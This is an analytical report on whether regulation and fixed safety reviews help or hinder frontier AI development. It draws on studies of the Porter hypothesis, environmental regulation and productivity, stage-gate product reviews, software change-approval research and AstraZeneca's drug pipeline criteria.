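Zhang and colleagues do not settle the matter. They write that their meta-analysis validates the narrow version, but they also found that command-and-control regulation, in which the government sets requirements directly, was the most consistent and effective at producing green innovation. These two claims are hard to reconcile unless "flexible" means something broader than it did to Porter.

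A flexible rule can also reduce invention, because it lets companies comply without inventing anything. In 1995 the United States replaced its traditional rules on sulphur dioxide from power stations with a market in permits. As Calel and Dechezleprêtre recount, patents for controlling sulphur dioxide then fell steeply, although patents for more effective scrubbers, the devices that remove sulphur from smoke, rose for a few years. Many power stations had switched to coal with less sulphur. Power companies responded to Europe's carbon market in a similar way at first. The market cut emissions by roughly 50 to 100 million tonnes a year in its first phase, and in models of the power sector, 26 to 88 million tonnes a year came from running gas plants ahead of coal plants. An AI company could respond to a flexible safety rule in the same way, by restricting a model to a few trusted customers instead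 of inventing a better safeguard.

Safety cases resemble performance standards more than taxes. Nobody charges an AI company for each unit of risk that remains after it satisfies its protocol, so we can infer little about safety cases from Herzer's result on taxes and permit trading. The closest evidence is the finding on performance standards, which comes from one survey. The incentive to innovate may last longer in AI, though, because a company has to make its safety case again for each more capable model, whereas a factory can meet an emissions limit once and keep running the same equipment for years.

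### Where the extra research comes from

Research that a rule prompts may displace other work. Jaffe and Palmer said they could not tell whether the research they found showed companies thinking in new ways or was merely "an expensive diversion" from their other projects. They also noted that the supply of researchers is roughly fixed in the short run, so when one industry hires more of them, another may have fewer.

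The survey results give some reason to worry about this. When Lanoie and colleagues measured a factory's total research spending instead of its environmental research budget, the effect of strict rules disappeared. Factories may have moved money from one kind of research to another, or environmental research may have been too small a part of the total for the effect to show up. Lanoie and colleagues cite earlier work by Wayne Gray and Ronald Shadbegian, which found that stricter air and water rules led American paper mills to invest in cleaner equipment, partly at the expense of investment that would have raised their output.

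A policymaker may want displacement. ITIF's *what do we know about environmental innovation* (2019) describes a study in which a 10% rise in fuel prices increased clean innovation by 10% and reduced innovation in dirty technologies by 6%. Someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast might likewise welcome a safety rule that drew researchers away from making models more capable. But losing those researchers would count against the claim that a protocol speeds up development.

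The European carbon market provides the best evidence against displacement. Calel and Dechezleprêtre found that regulated companies also filed 1.9% more patents for other technologies, so their low-carbon work did not crowd out the rest. The finding covers only those companies, which could still have hired engineers away from others. It also may not carry over to AI. The carbon price averaged about €10 a tonne, and the market added 84 patents across more than 3,000 companies, so it probably required few additional researchers. A frontier AI company has a limited supply of chips and of people who can train and test its largest models, so required safety work could take both away from other research.

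Even where the extra research displaces nothing, it may not save money, because a company may never use what it patents. Calel's *Adopt or Innovate* (2020) found that the carbon market led British companies to spend more on low-carbon research and file more low-carbon patents, without necessarily reducing their emissions per unit of output in the short term. In the American sulphur market, by contrast, patenting fell after 1995, but so did the cost of complying, according to work by Dallas Burtraw that Lanoie and colleagues cite. Judging the two schemes by their patents would therefore have given the wrong idea about which one was making compliance cheaper.

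Lanoie and colleagues are unusual in having followed the effect all the way from rules to research to profits. Very strict rules raised the probability that a factory had an environmental research budget by 0.037, and having such a budget raised the probability that the factory made a profit by 0.49. The gain from innovation is the product of the two:

*0.037 × 0.49 ≈ 0.018*

But strict rules also had a direct effect of −0.078 on the probability of making a profit. Innovation made up for a little under a quarter of this loss, so a factory under very strict rules was still about 6 percentage points less likely to be profitable. Porter and van der Linde had allowed for partial offsets like this, but Lanoie and colleagues found no support for the strong version of the hypothesis.

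I would not lean on the exact fraction.

The gain from research was no longer statistically significant when Lanoie and colleagues measured performance by sales instead of profits. An earlier draft, Lanoie and Ambec's *Environmental policy, innovation and performance*, had reported "qualified support" for the strong version from the same survey.

### What the weak version predicts for an AI company

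If the weak version holds for AI, safeguards at a company with a binding protocol should get cheaper and better over time. Suppose a filter against biological misuse at first adds 20% to the computing cost of each answer and wrongly blocks one harmless question in 100. After two years of work, the company might have a filter that is just as hard to get around but adds only 5% to the cost and blocks one harmless question in 1,000. Anthropic has reported a fall in the computing cost of its misuse filters, but that alone would not show that the protocol caused the fall. Computing gets cheaper anyway, and a company has commercial reasons to block fewer harmless questions.

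A fair test would compare the cost of safeguards that a protocol requires with the cost of similar safeguards that it doesn't require. It would hold the required level of protection fixed, because a company can also make safeguards cheaper by weakening them. If both costs fell equally fast, the protocol probably had little to do with the decline.

The prediction could also fail if companies expect the regulator to respond to better pollution controls with a tighter limit. Jaffe and Palmer mention a 1978 argument by Roger McCain that this expectation may discourage companies from inventing such controls. An AI company might similarly hesitate to show that a much stronger safeguard is feasible if lawmakers would then require it of everyone. A company that writes its own protocol has less reason to fear this, but it can also relax the requirement instead of doing the research.

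## Do rules make firms more productive? Studies of the strong Porter hypothesis

Cheaper safeguards and extra patents support the strong version only if they save or earn a company more than it spends on compliance. In *The Impact of Environmental Regulation on Firm and Country Competitiveness*, Cohen and Tubb (2018) gathered more than 2,000 estimates from 103 publications on how environmental rules affect productivity or competitiveness. Some estimates were positive and some negative, but the most likely result was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

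That is weaker than a finding of no effect, because a study with a wide margin of error can miss a real gain or loss of several percent. The 2,000 estimates are also not independent. Each publication supplied about 20 on average, and a researcher who runs the same data with different controls gets a new estimate each time.

### Why countries can gain when factories lose

Cohen and Tubb found positive effects more often in studies of states, regions and countries than in studies of factories, firms and industries. One likely reason is that a rule can change which firms survive. Suppose an industry has two factories of the same size. One makes 120 units from a given amount of labour and materials, and the other makes 80, for an average of 100. A new rule cuts each factory's output by 5%, to 114 and 76. The weaker factory closes, and its workers and materials move to the stronger one. The industry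 now makes 114 units from the same inputs that used to produce an average of 100, even though the rule made both factories less productive.

Companies that sell clean equipment may also gain, which a study of the factories that buy the equipment would miss. Studies of whole countries can include these gains, but it is harder to tell whether strict rules caused high productivity. A country may pass strict rules because it is already doing well, or weak firms may lobby successfully against them. Attempts to correct for this have had mixed results. Cohen and Tubb found more support for the strong version in studies that used an instrumental variable, a method for isolating changes in regulation that productivity did not cause. When Hille and Möbius made a similar correction in 2019, the positive effect they had found was no longer significant.

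Cohen and Tubb conclude that their findings are consistent with strict but flexible rules making a country more competitive over time. This is a modest claim, since results for countries were also most likely to be statistically insignificant.

An AI company deciding alone whether to adopt a protocol should look at the results for firms, because a higher national average doesn't help it if it is the one that shrinks. A government can reasonably look at the results for countries, but it should be careful with the argument about closures. When a few companies do most of the frontier work, losing one removes a large part of the industry and may leave the others with less competition.

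### How economists measure productivity

Most of the studies that follow use total factor productivity, which is the amount a plant produces from a given quantity of labour, equipment, materials and energy:

*productivity = output ÷ weighted combination of inputs*

The weights reflect each input's share of the plant's costs. A plant that makes 5% more from the same inputs is 5% more productive.

Pollution control lowers this figure unless something offsets it, because clean air doesn't count as output. If a plant moves 5% of its inputs into pollution control, it still pays for all of them, but only 95% produce anything it can sell. To make up the loss, the remaining inputs must become about 5.3% more productive (1 ÷ 0.95), and the strong Porter hypothesis requires a larger gain than that. An AI company that gave 5% of its staff and chips to safety testing would look 5% less productive in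 the same way, even if the tests prevented a disaster.

### Los Angeles refineries and American factories

The Los Angeles area had some of the dirtiest air in the United States in the 1980s, and its local regulator had imposed 11 rules on oil refineries. *Environmental Regulation and Productivity* (Berman and Bui 1998, published in a journal in 2001) compared these refineries with others around the country. It estimated that the average refinery invested about $3 million when it had to comply with a rule and another $5 million when the regulator tightened one. Berman and Bui could also measure most of each refinery's inputs and outputs in physical quantities such as barrels. This matters because a jump in prices can make a refinery look more productive when it has produced nothing extra.

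Between 1987 and 1992, while several of the rules were taking effect, the Los Angeles refineries' productivity index rose from 1.07 to 1.10. The national figure fell from 1.14 to 1.12. The difference between the two changes is the estimated gain:

*(1.10 − 1.07) − (1.12 − 1.14) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points*

Managers and engineers told Berman and Bui that the gain came from redesigning their processes to comply with the rules, for example by using waste gases to generate electricity.

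The standard error was about 7 points, so the gain was not statistically significant. Berman and Bui reply that their data for 1982 and 1992 cover nearly every refinery in the country and show the same 5-point gain, so the gain is not an accident of sampling. They add that pollution control cost the Los Angeles refineries about 2% of their output, so productivity should have fallen if the spending had been pure waste.

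This is a reasonable answer to whether the gain happened, but it doesn't show that the rules caused it. Productivity at the Los Angeles refineries was 2 points below the national average in 1977, 7 points below in 1982 and 2 points below again in 1992. The gap widened mostly before the main rules took effect, so the refineries may simply have been recovering. The study is better evidence that a company can spend heavily on compliance without a lasting loss of productivity than that the spending makes it more productive.

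Berman and Bui suggest that refineries elsewhere didn't copy the new methods because the equipment was expensive and unproven, so it made sense to wait and see how it worked and whether their own regulators would require it. On this account, no refinery had overlooked an obvious saving, and the rule made those in Los Angeles take a gamble that others had sensibly declined. The gamble seems to have succeeded, but a different rule might force companies into one that fails.

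*The Effects of Environmental Regulation on the Competitiveness of U.S. Manufacturing* (Greenstone, List and Syverson, 2012) tested the same idea across American manufacturing. Under the Clean Air Act, the federal government decides each year whether each county meets its standards for several pollutants. If a county fails the standard for one pollutant, factories there that emit a lot of it face stricter rules. Counties move in and out of compliance, sometimes because wind carries in pollution from elsewhere. Greenstone and colleagues could therefore compare the same factory in strict and lenient years, and use cleaner factories in the same county to account for local booms and slumps.

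They found that the stricter rules lowered the productivity of surviving factories by 2.6%.

| | Berman and Bui | Greenstone and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Plants | US oil refineries, 1977–1992 | US factories, 1972–1993, with nearly 1.2 million yearly records |
| Rules | 11 local rules around Los Angeles | Federal air-quality rules in counties that failed a standard |
| Compared with | Refineries elsewhere | The same factories in other years, and cleaner factories nearby |
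| Output measured in | Mostly physical quantities | Dollars |
| Estimated effect | Gain of 5 points | Loss of 2.6% |
| Standard error | About 7 points | 0.6 points |

The two studies conflict less than their main results suggest. When Greenstone and colleagues looked at refineries separately, they found an overall effect close to zero. Rules on carbon monoxide seemed to make refineries more productive, while rules on sulphur dioxide made them less productive. Productivity rose 2.5% at pulp and paper mills but fell about 17% at organic chemical plants. That fall amounted to roughly $9.2 billion of lost output a year, out of an estimated loss of about $11 billion for all the affected factories. So the average loss came largely from one industry, and the rules had little clear effect on several others.

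A defender of Porter could also object that regulators in these counties often told factories which equipment to install. It is harder to argue that the factories needed more time. Among factories open for at least three years, the loss was 1.7% when Greenstone and colleagues counted only the current year's rules, and 3.1% when they added the effects of the previous two years' rules.

### Closed factories and higher prices

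Studies of surviving factories can underestimate how much a rule reduces productivity, because the factories that suffered most may have shut down and dropped out of the data. In the counties with stricter rules, a heavily polluting factory's chance of closing in a given year rose by about 0.4 percentage points, from a normal rate of 3.7%. When Greenstone and colleagues allowed for these closures, the estimated productivity loss grew from 2.6% to 3.3%.

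Price changes can bias the estimates in the same direction. Most surveys record a factory's output in dollars, so a factory that makes less but charges more can look just as productive as before. Greenstone and colleagues could check this for ready-mixed concrete, because the census records how many cubic yards each plant sells. The stricter rules lowered productivity by only 0.6% when output was measured in dollars. But prices had risen by 2.7%, and the loss was 3.3% when output was measured in cubic yards, although with so few plants that figure was not quite statistically significant.

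Across manufacturing as a whole, they estimated that when productivity falls by 1%, prices rise by about 0.35%. Sales per unit of input then fall by only 0.65%, so a measured loss of 2.6% implies a real one of 4% (2.6 ÷ 0.65). With the closures included, they put the total at 4.8%, or about $21 billion a year, which was 8.8% of manufacturing profits at the time. This estimate leaves out the benefits of cleaner air, so it can't be used to judge whether the rules were worthwhile for the country.

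When a concrete plant raises its prices to pass costs on to customers, its profit falls less than its productivity. Passing costs on is easier when competitors face the same rule, as they did in the Los Angeles fuel market.

### Leaders and laggards

An average can hide firms that gain. Albrizio, Koźluk and Zipperer looked for them in a 2017 study that the OECD's *Productivity growth, environmental policies and the Porter Hypothesis* summarises. They used the OECD's index of policy strictness and averaged the changes in it over three years so that firms had time to adapt. Their data on firms covered 11 countries from 2000 to 2009. In simplified form, one of their main results was

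*effect on a firm's productivity growth = tightening × (0.34 − 0.15 × distance from the frontier)*

"Tightening" combines the change in policy with how polluting the firm's industry is. The most productive 5% of firms in the industry set the frontier. A firm at the frontier has a distance of zero and gains the most. The term in brackets falls to 0.19 at a distance of 1 and to −0.11 at a distance of 3, where the firm loses. When the researchers applied the formula to the actual distribution of firms, about a fifth clearly gained and the least productive half lost.

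Whole industries did better. In the 17 countries with industry data, productivity growth rose in the short term in industries near the frontier and didn't fall in any industry. The researchers think this is because weak firms closed, as in the example of the two factories. They found that firms further from the frontier were less likely to survive, which fits that explanation but doesn't confirm it. The strongest firms may have gained because they had better technology and easier access to money, or because the rule hurt their competitors more.

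The OECD's review of earlier work shows a similar split. Recent studies of industries mostly find positive effects or none, while recent studies of firms tend to find negative ones.

The largest recent study is less favourable to Porter. *Environmental regulation and productivity growth in the euro area* (Benatti, Groiss and colleagues, 2024) followed nearly three million firms in six countries from 2003 to 2019. Few of these firms report their carbon emissions, so the researchers trained a machine-learning model on about 35,000 that do and used it to classify the rest as high or low polluters. They then tracked productivity for five years after each time policy tightened.

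A large tightening had little effect on low polluters, but it cut high polluters' productivity growth by about 4 percentage points over the five years. The typical high polluter's productivity would otherwise have grown by about 2.6% a year, or 13% in total, so it lost nearly a third of its growth. Benatti and colleagues also looked at whole countries and did not find the gains that Cohen and Tubb's results might lead you to expect. In countries with high emissions per person, a large tightening lowered productivity by about 2.8% after five years.

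They rejected the strong version as a general claim, but some polluting firms coped much better than others. Firms lost less if they were already more productive, had more patents, or got a larger share of their funding from shareholders. A firm's age made no clear difference. Very large firms even had positive productivity growth three years after rules tightened. This last result needs some caution because the study measures output by revenue, and very large firms may be better able to raise their prices.

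The type of policy mattered too. Over five years, emission limits and similar standards hurt high polluters the most, while taxes and permit trading hurt them less. Subsidies for green technology hurt them at first and helped later, but a subsidy is a weak test of Porter's idea because the government pays part of the cost.

Benatti and colleagues acknowledge that five years may be too short for new technology to raise productivity. Gallo (2025), in *Green Investment and Productivity Dynamics*, reports that stricter rules encouraged investment in renewable energy equipment, which raised productivity in the medium term. But the net effect on a firm also depends on what else it spends to comply with the rules.

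The strong version is probably false as a general claim. The typical regulated firm does not become more productive, and heavily exposed firms often lose several percent of their productivity. In the factory survey by Lanoie and colleagues, innovation recovered only part of the cost of regulation. But rules plausibly do raise productivity occasionally. Los Angeles refineries, paper mills and the most productive firms in several countries all show gains, though each of these findings can be disputed.

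### From refineries to AI companies

Like the firms that gain, a frontier AI company has plenty of money and skilled researchers, and it invents a great deal. But it may not be a frontier firm in the economists' sense, which means producing high output from given inputs, because it may have used enormous amounts of computing power to build its highly capable models. It is also the main target of AI safety rules, so it resembles the high polluters in the euro-area study more than the average firm. The closest comparison is a high polluter that is also large, inventive and well financed, which suggests a smaller loss than average, and perhaps a gain.

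*Environmental Regulation And International Competitiveness*, a critical review, argues that a fair test of Porter's idea should pay particular attention to well-designed rules in high-value sectors. Frontier AI is such a sector, so this is another reason not to rely too much on averages from heavy industry. The argument weakens the case against the strong version of the hypothesis in AI, but is not evidence that the hypothesis is true there.

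The refineries gained partly by using gases they had been throwing away. An AI company might gain in a similar way if its safety logs also helped engineers learn why training runs fail.

Inputs are harder to compare between factories and AI companies. A factory that needs more staff for pollution control can usually hire them, so the rule costs it money. An AI company that is short of chips and specialist researchers has to take them from other work, so it loses time as well. Total factor productivity doesn't account for when output arrives, so it misses this delay.

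In a fast-growing industry, it also matters a great deal whether a rule causes a single loss or slows growth year after year. Suppose again that an AI company's computing power and efficiency together bring a ninefold gain each year. If safety work permanently takes a fixed share of the computing power, the company falls behind by

*delay in years = ln(1 ÷ (1 − share lost)) ÷ ln(9)*

A loss of 4.8%, the corrected figure for American factories, would put the company about 8 days behind, and a loss of 20% about 37 days. In both cases it would then keep growing as fast as before. But if a rule cut its rate of growth by a third, as a large tightening did for high polluters in the euro area, a year's progress would take 18 months, and the company would fall further behind every year. The 37-day delay could also grow if the company uses its models to do research, because weaker models would slow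 that research.

The timing of any benefits is different too. Economists look for Porter's gains over three to five years, which is too slow for an AI company that has to build new safeguards for each model. But if the company can reuse its tests and monitoring, it could see savings much sooner than a refinery, where engineers have to wait years to replace a boiler.

Researchers would also struggle to define an AI company's output. A barrel of petrol in 1992 was much like one in 1987, but an hour of work by an AI model changes greatly in quality from year to year. Its price may fall while its quality improves, so revenue would be a poor measure of output.

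Finally, these studies mostly concern government-imposed rules. Berman and Bui warn that the plants that clean up voluntarily may be those that can do so most easily. Similarly, if AI companies with strict voluntary protocols develop models faster, they may have adopted the protocols because it was easy for them. A law that imposed the same protocols on everyone could cost the other companies much more.

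## Do fixed reviews speed up product development? Stage-gate studies

Management researchers have studied development time more directly than economists have, because many manufacturers already put new products through fixed reviews. The best-known method is the stage-gate process, which splits development into stages separated by reviews. Each review has set criteria to decide whether work continues. Robert Cooper, a Canadian business professor, introduced the name in 1988.

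### How a gate works

*Stage-Gate®* (Cooper, 2026) describes five stages for a major product: a team sketches the idea, builds a business case, develops the product, tests it and launches it. Before each stage, senior managers hold a meeting, called a gate, to decide whether to pay for that stage. They tell the team in advance what to bring, such as a cost estimate or the results of a customer trial. They judge this material against criteria for how ready the project is and how much it is likely to earn. They can let the project go ahead, kill it, put it on hold or send it back for more work. If it goes ahead, they assign the staff and money for the next stage at the same meeting.

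Cooper compares this to poker, in which players bet more as they see more cards. Suppose a company has ten product ideas, and each costs $1 million to study and $20 million to develop. If the company studies all ten and develops the best four, it spends $90 million. If it develops all ten without studying them, it spends $200 million. Developing only four also lets engineers split their time among fewer projects, so those four may finish sooner.

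A frontier AI company can't expect much of this benefit from a safety protocol. It trains only a few very large models, so if a review stops one, there may be no other project of that size for its staff to join. Stage-gate reviews are also mainly about whether a product will make money, while safety reviews are about whether it is dangerous. But in both cases managers set the criteria before they see the results, so the stage-gate studies are still a useful guide to how that affects speed.

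### What managers say about their own companies

Cooper writes that companies using stage-gates often shorten development by 30%, but cites a Wikipedia article for this figure. Surveys provide better evidence, though in most of them managers rate their own companies or projects.

Cooper and Edgett (2012), in *Best Practices in the Idea-to-Launch Process and Its Governance*, analysed questionnaires from 211 businesses. Respondents scored their own business from 0 to 10 on profit from new products relative to research spending, success in meeting sales targets, and success in meeting profit targets. Cooper and Edgett classed 12.9% of the businesses (about 27) as best performers and 17.4% (about 37) as worst performers. Of the best performers, 90% had a clear, defined process for developing products, compared with 44.4% of the worst. Some 60% of the best performers had a process that people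 really used, compared with 18.5% of the worst.

None of the three scores measures speed. A manager who thinks the business is doing well is also likely to speak well of its process, which would produce a link between the two even if the process had no effect. Nearly three-quarters of all the businesses, or roughly 155, had a formal process, but only about 24 of those were best performers. Cooper and Edgett also had a commercial interest in the result, since they founded a company that sells stage-gate systems. They recruited some of the respondents from their own institute's mailing list.

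The Product Development and Management Association runs a larger survey that includes questions about speed. Knudsen and colleagues (2023) reported its 2021 results from 651 companies in 37 countries. The best companies developed every type of product faster than the rest, according to *Best practices in new product development* (2023), a summary of the findings. Copenhagen Business School's *What separates the Best from the Rest in Global Innovation?* attributes their speed to more disciplined development.

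That is some support for fixed reviews, but it is not specific to gates. Cooper quotes the survey's researchers as crediting faster development to formal processes in general, including agile methods, in which a team works in short cycles and revises its plans between them. Knudsen and colleagues also found that no single practice was necessary or sufficient for the best performance. A well-run company probably has a formal process, good engineers and enough money, and a survey taken at one moment can't easily separate their effects.

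*Accelerating product developments via phase-gate processes* is a smaller but more detailed field study, covering 43 product developments in 18 companies. It concluded that gates can considerably shorten the time to market, provided that companies install and manage them properly. Because all 18 companies used gates, the study is a better guide to running them well than to whether a company should have them.

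### Strict gates and novel products

Cooper's *Perspective third-generation new product processes*, an early critique of how companies used gates, described the existing systems as generally beneficial but too slow and too bureaucratic. A later study suggested that the problem was worse for unfamiliar products.

Sethi and Iqbal (2008), in *Stage-Gate Controls, Learning Failure, and Adverse Effect on Novel New Products*, surveyed 120 projects that used stage-gates. They found a chain of effects:

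1. When managers repeatedly applied strict, objective criteria, projects became less flexible.
2. Inflexible projects were more likely to fail to learn, especially if the company's technology was changing quickly.
3. Failure to learn hurt a product's sales performance if the product was novel.

For example, a team might win approval for a medical device with a ten-hour battery, then learn halfway through that doctors would prefer a much smaller device that runs for four hours. If the next gate still requires ten hours, the team could end up building what it promised and selling few devices. With a new version of an existing device, the managers would probably have known what doctors wanted before they wrote the criteria.

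Since every project in the sample had gates, Sethi and Iqbal compared strict gates with looser ones, and the results don't show that novel products do better without gates. They also measured the products' market performance, not their development time. And the survey can't rule out that managers were stricter with projects that already worried them. Still, the finding is important for AI, where the technology changes quickly and companies can't fully predict what a new model will do.

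Companies have tried to keep their gates but make them more flexible. In the survey by Cooper and Edgett, 75% of the best performers had a flexible process, twice the share among the worst performers. A flexible process might have five gates for a major new product and three for a small improvement. *Modified stage-gate(r) regimes in new product development* drew on 72 engineering managers in the car industry and found that companies modified their gates to make development more efficient, without giving up much novelty in their products. These results again rely on managers' reports.

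Sethi and Iqbal found that conditional approval, which lets a project move on before it has met all the criteria, did not reduce the harm from strict gates. A likely reason is that the team still has to meet the same criteria later. Baxter and colleagues go further and argue that stage-gates are poorly suited to projects so uncertain that the team may have to change the basic concept or the intended customers.

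A team's expertise may matter as well. *Between flexibility and discipline in new product development* (2018) compared two teams that made award-winning products with two that failed, all in the same setting. One of the successful teams had both expertise and freedom, and used them to redefine its product halfway through. Four teams are too few to establish a rule, but experts plausibly make better use of freedom than beginners do. This would favour looser reviews at frontier AI companies if expertise in building models also made people good at judging the models' dangers.

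Cooper has since come to favour much looser gates. Cooper and Zhao (2026), in *New Product Governance in a Time-Compressed World*, cite a success rate of only 30% for projects that managers approve for development, and concede that "all this gating rigor has not delivered consistently better decisions". They want managers to let a project continue unless there is a good reason to stop it, and to spend the gate meeting planning the next tests. Some of their evidence comes from Zhao's observations of Chinese companies, which often overlap design, manufacturing and customer trials.

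This proposal resembles the conditional approval that Sethi and Iqbal found unhelpful, but it also lets teams change the product as they learn. Its weakness is that a bad project can keep going because nobody stops it. Cooper and Zhao suggest that managers watch live figures on each project and call a review when the figures turn bad. They found no existing dashboard that does this continuously for product development, so the idea is largely untested.

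### Outside approval of software changes

Software companies can measure speed more easily than manufacturers because they may change a product many times a day. Some require a change advisory board, a committee from outside the team, to approve changes before they go live. Many people imagine an AI safety review as something similar.

The 2018 book *Accelerate*, by Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim, examined the effects of outside approval using industry surveys from 2014 to 2017, as Octopus Deploy's *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work* recounts. The surveys were part of DORA, a research programme on software delivery. Teams that needed outside approval took longer to deliver a change, released changes less often, and took longer to restore service after a failure, and their changes were no less likely to fail. Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* quotes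 the book's conclusion that outside approval is "worse than having no change approval process at all".

DORA examined the question again in its 2019 report. According to DORA's *Streamlining change approval*, formal outside review again went with slower delivery, and there was no evidence that it went with fewer failures. DORA explains this partly by the size of each release. If a team finishes five changes a day and a board meets once a week, the team releases 25 changes together. If the service then breaks, its engineers have 25 possible causes to investigate, instead of the one or two they would have had if they had released each change when it was ready.

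The people on a board may also know too little about a change to spot what is wrong with it. High Scalability's *The Swedbank Outage shows that Change Controls don't work* (2023) describes a study in which Britain's financial regulator examined about a million changes to live systems. Boards approved more than 90% of major changes, and at some firms they rejected no changes in 2019. A high approval rate doesn't prove that a review is useless, because engineers may prepare more carefully when they know someone will check their work. But if this made changes safer, DORA should have found fewer failures.

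That last step is open to doubt because some companies set up boards after a run of failures, according to Octopus Deploy, which sells software for releasing changes. Suppose such a company's failure rate was 20% and its board cut it to 15%, the same rate as at companies that never needed a board. A survey would then find no link between boards and failures, even though the board had prevented a quarter of that company's failures. DORA's finding on speed is easier to believe, because waiting for a meeting takes time. Octopus Deploy reports from a survey of approval methods that organisations with cross-department committees scored 40–60% lower on delivery than those with very complex approval chains but no committee, which it blames on the difficulty of scheduling meetings.

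DORA recommends having a colleague on the team check each change while automated tests look for faults, and saving closer scrutiny for high-risk changes. Its 2019 research also found that teams performed better when they knew the approval steps from submission to acceptance and were confident of getting through them in good time. This finding is the most direct support in these studies for setting review procedures in advance. Even a company that keeps a slow process can gain by making it predictable.

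### AstraZeneca before and after 2011

The drug company AstraZeneca has published an unusually frank account of its own gates. A new drug first goes through laboratory and animal tests. Phase I trials then check mainly whether it is safe in people, Phase II trials whether it seems to work, and large Phase III trials whether it works well enough to sell. BioPharma Dive reported that AstraZeneca reviewed 142 of its projects from 2005 to 2010 and compared their success rates with the industry's.

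| | AstraZeneca | Industry |
|---|---|---|
| Passed Phase I | 59% | 48% |
| Passed Phase II | 15% | 29% |
| Passed Phase III | 60% | 67% |
| All three rates multiplied | 5% | 9% |

AstraZeneca was better than its competitors at getting drugs through Phase I, but much worse at Phase II. Krol (2014), in *At AstraZeneca, Occasion for Introspection*, explains that the company had judged teams by how many compounds they had in testing, so teams pushed forward anything that met minimal standards. One team developed seven backup drugs so alike that all failed because of the same toxic effect. In 40% of the projects that closed because the drug didn't work, the team said it had lacked either clear evidence linking the drug's target to the disease or a good animal model of the disease.

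In 2011 AstraZeneca adopted five explicit criteria, which required a team to show that it had the right biological target, the right tissue, adequate safety, the right patients and enough commercial potential. Senchaudhuri reports in *Maximizing Preclinical Knowledge for Optimal R&D* that the company started 287 discovery programmes between 2005 and 2010 and 76 between 2012 and 2016. Backups fell from 28% of the portfolio to under 7%. The share of candidate drugs that made it from selection to the end of Phase III rose from 4% to 19%. Over roughly the same period the industry average fell from 6% to 4%, according to an Endpoints News article on Mene Pangalos, AstraZeneca's departing head of research.

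PharmaTimes' *What goes up…* (2018) points out that during this nearly fivefold rise in AstraZeneca's success rate, the number of drugs entering Phase III stayed about the same, while the number under investigation fell sharply. If a company starts 100 drugs and four succeed, its success rate is 4%. If it starts only 21 and four succeed, the rate is 19%. The company saves the cost of 79 failures, which is a large gain, but patients get the same number of new drugs.

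The record also doesn't show that the criteria made each drug arrive sooner. Around 2007, before AstraZeneca adopted the criteria, another programme had cut two and a half years from its development time while expanding the pipeline to 157 projects, according to Pharmaceutical Executive's *A crush of Phase III failures triggered an R&D turnaround at AstraZeneca*. The company was getting faster in the same years that most of its drugs were failing. An AI company could make a similar mistake if it tracked how quickly models passed each review but ignored how often it had to repair them afterwards.

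It is also hard to say how much of the improvement came from the criteria. *Six decades of evidence*, a reply in a debate about animal testing, notes that AstraZeneca also changed its laboratory models, safety tests and choice of patients. The company had been doing unusually badly before these changes, so some recovery was likely anyway. BioCentury's *R is for readout* (2018) adds that the results cover well-established drug targets, and that a better test would be whether the criteria speed up work on novel biology. As in Sethi and Iqbal's study, explicit criteria have their best record where people already know roughly what a good product looks like.

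Stopping a failure early saves money. Roland and Baker, in *A New Look at R&D Productivity*, modelled two drug companies that each got 10% of their drugs from the start of Phase I to an application for approval. The companies differed only in when the other 90% failed. The one whose drugs mostly failed early spent $2.9 billion per approved drug, and the one with more late failures spent $3.5 billion.

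### The arithmetic of one gate

The same reasoning applies to time. The formula at the start of the report subtracted the time saved by catching faults from the time a review adds. A fuller version also allows for false alarms and for flaws that the reviewers miss:

*net weeks added = r + f·w − p·d·(L − E)*

Here r is the review time on the critical path, f is the chance of a false alarm, and w is the wait a false alarm causes. The product has a serious flaw with probability p, and the gate finds such a flaw with probability d. L is the time lost if people find the flaw late, and E is the time lost if the gate finds it early. A positive result means the gate delays the project on average.

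The numbers in this example are hypothetical. A review adds two weeks to the critical path, and one time in ten it raises a false alarm that adds another two weeks. The expected delay is 2 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.2 weeks. A serious flaw adds 14 weeks if it is found late and three if reviewers catch it at the gate, which they do 70% of the time. If the product certainly had a serious flaw, the gate would save 0.7 × (14 − 3) = 7.7 weeks on average.

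If the chance of a serious flaw is 20%, the gate adds 2.2 weeks and saves 1.5, so the project finishes about 0.7 weeks later. If the chance is 40%, the gate saves about 3.1 weeks, so the project finishes about 0.9 weeks sooner. The gate breaks even when the chance is 2.2 ÷ 7.7, or about 29%.

The gate's design can matter more than how often products have flaws. The table shows the effect of changing one feature of the example at a time. Its numbers are also illustrative.

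| Change to the example | Weeks added when p = 0.2 | Break-even p |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 | 0.29 |
| Most of the review runs alongside other work (r = 0.5) | −0.8 | 0.09 |
| The review comes late (E = 10) | 1.6 | 0.79 |
| The reviewers know the product less well (d = 0.3) | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| The criteria fit the product badly (f = 0.4, w = 4) | 2.1 | 0.47 |

When most of the review runs alongside other work, the gate saves time even if only one product in ten has a serious flaw. A late gate saves time overall only if nearly four in five products have such a flaw, because finding it at that stage saves only four weeks.

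Each additional gate saves less time than the one before. Suppose the chance of a flaw is 40%. A gate that finds 70% of flaws leaves a 12% chance that one remains. A second gate that takes as long and finds the same share of flaws would then save only 0.12 × 7.7, or about 0.9 weeks, but add 2.2 weeks of review. Overall, the first gate shortens the project by 0.9 weeks and the second lengthens it by 1.3, so a company with both finishes later than a company with neither. This estimate still overstates the second gate's savings, since reviewers who repeat the same tests will tend to miss the same flaws.

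The formula counts only the developer's time, so if a model helps someone attack a hospital and the company never has to retrain it, L is zero and the gate appears to save nothing. A safety review can be worth having even if it slows the company down.

### Which kind of gate is an AI safety review?

Together, the studies and the arithmetic suggest that a review is most likely to save time if it comes early, uses automated tests, runs in parallel with other work and has criteria the team understands. It is most likely to waste time if it comes late, depends on a committee outside the team, or applies rigid criteria to novel work. DORA's surveys support the points about automation, clarity and committees fairly well. The point about novel work comes mainly from Sethi and Iqbal's study of 120 projects.

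AI safety reviews have features of both kinds. OpenAI's automated tests and preset scores are close to what DORA would advise. But executives make the final decision on the advice of an internal safety committee. This counts as outside approval under DORA's definition, even though everyone involved works for the same company.

The committee probably does less harm in frontier AI than in ordinary software. A company releases a few frontier models a year, so it can schedule the meetings well ahead, and DORA itself leaves it to senior managers to weigh launch dates against serious risk. The delays would grow if the committee had to approve every small model update or every new tool for the company's own AI agents.

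AstraZeneca's teams sent weak drugs forward when the company rewarded them for quantity, which is a good reason not to leave the decision to the product team. An AI company could get most of the speed that DORA describes by letting the product team run the tests during development, and most of the protection by having a separate group choose the tests and check the results.

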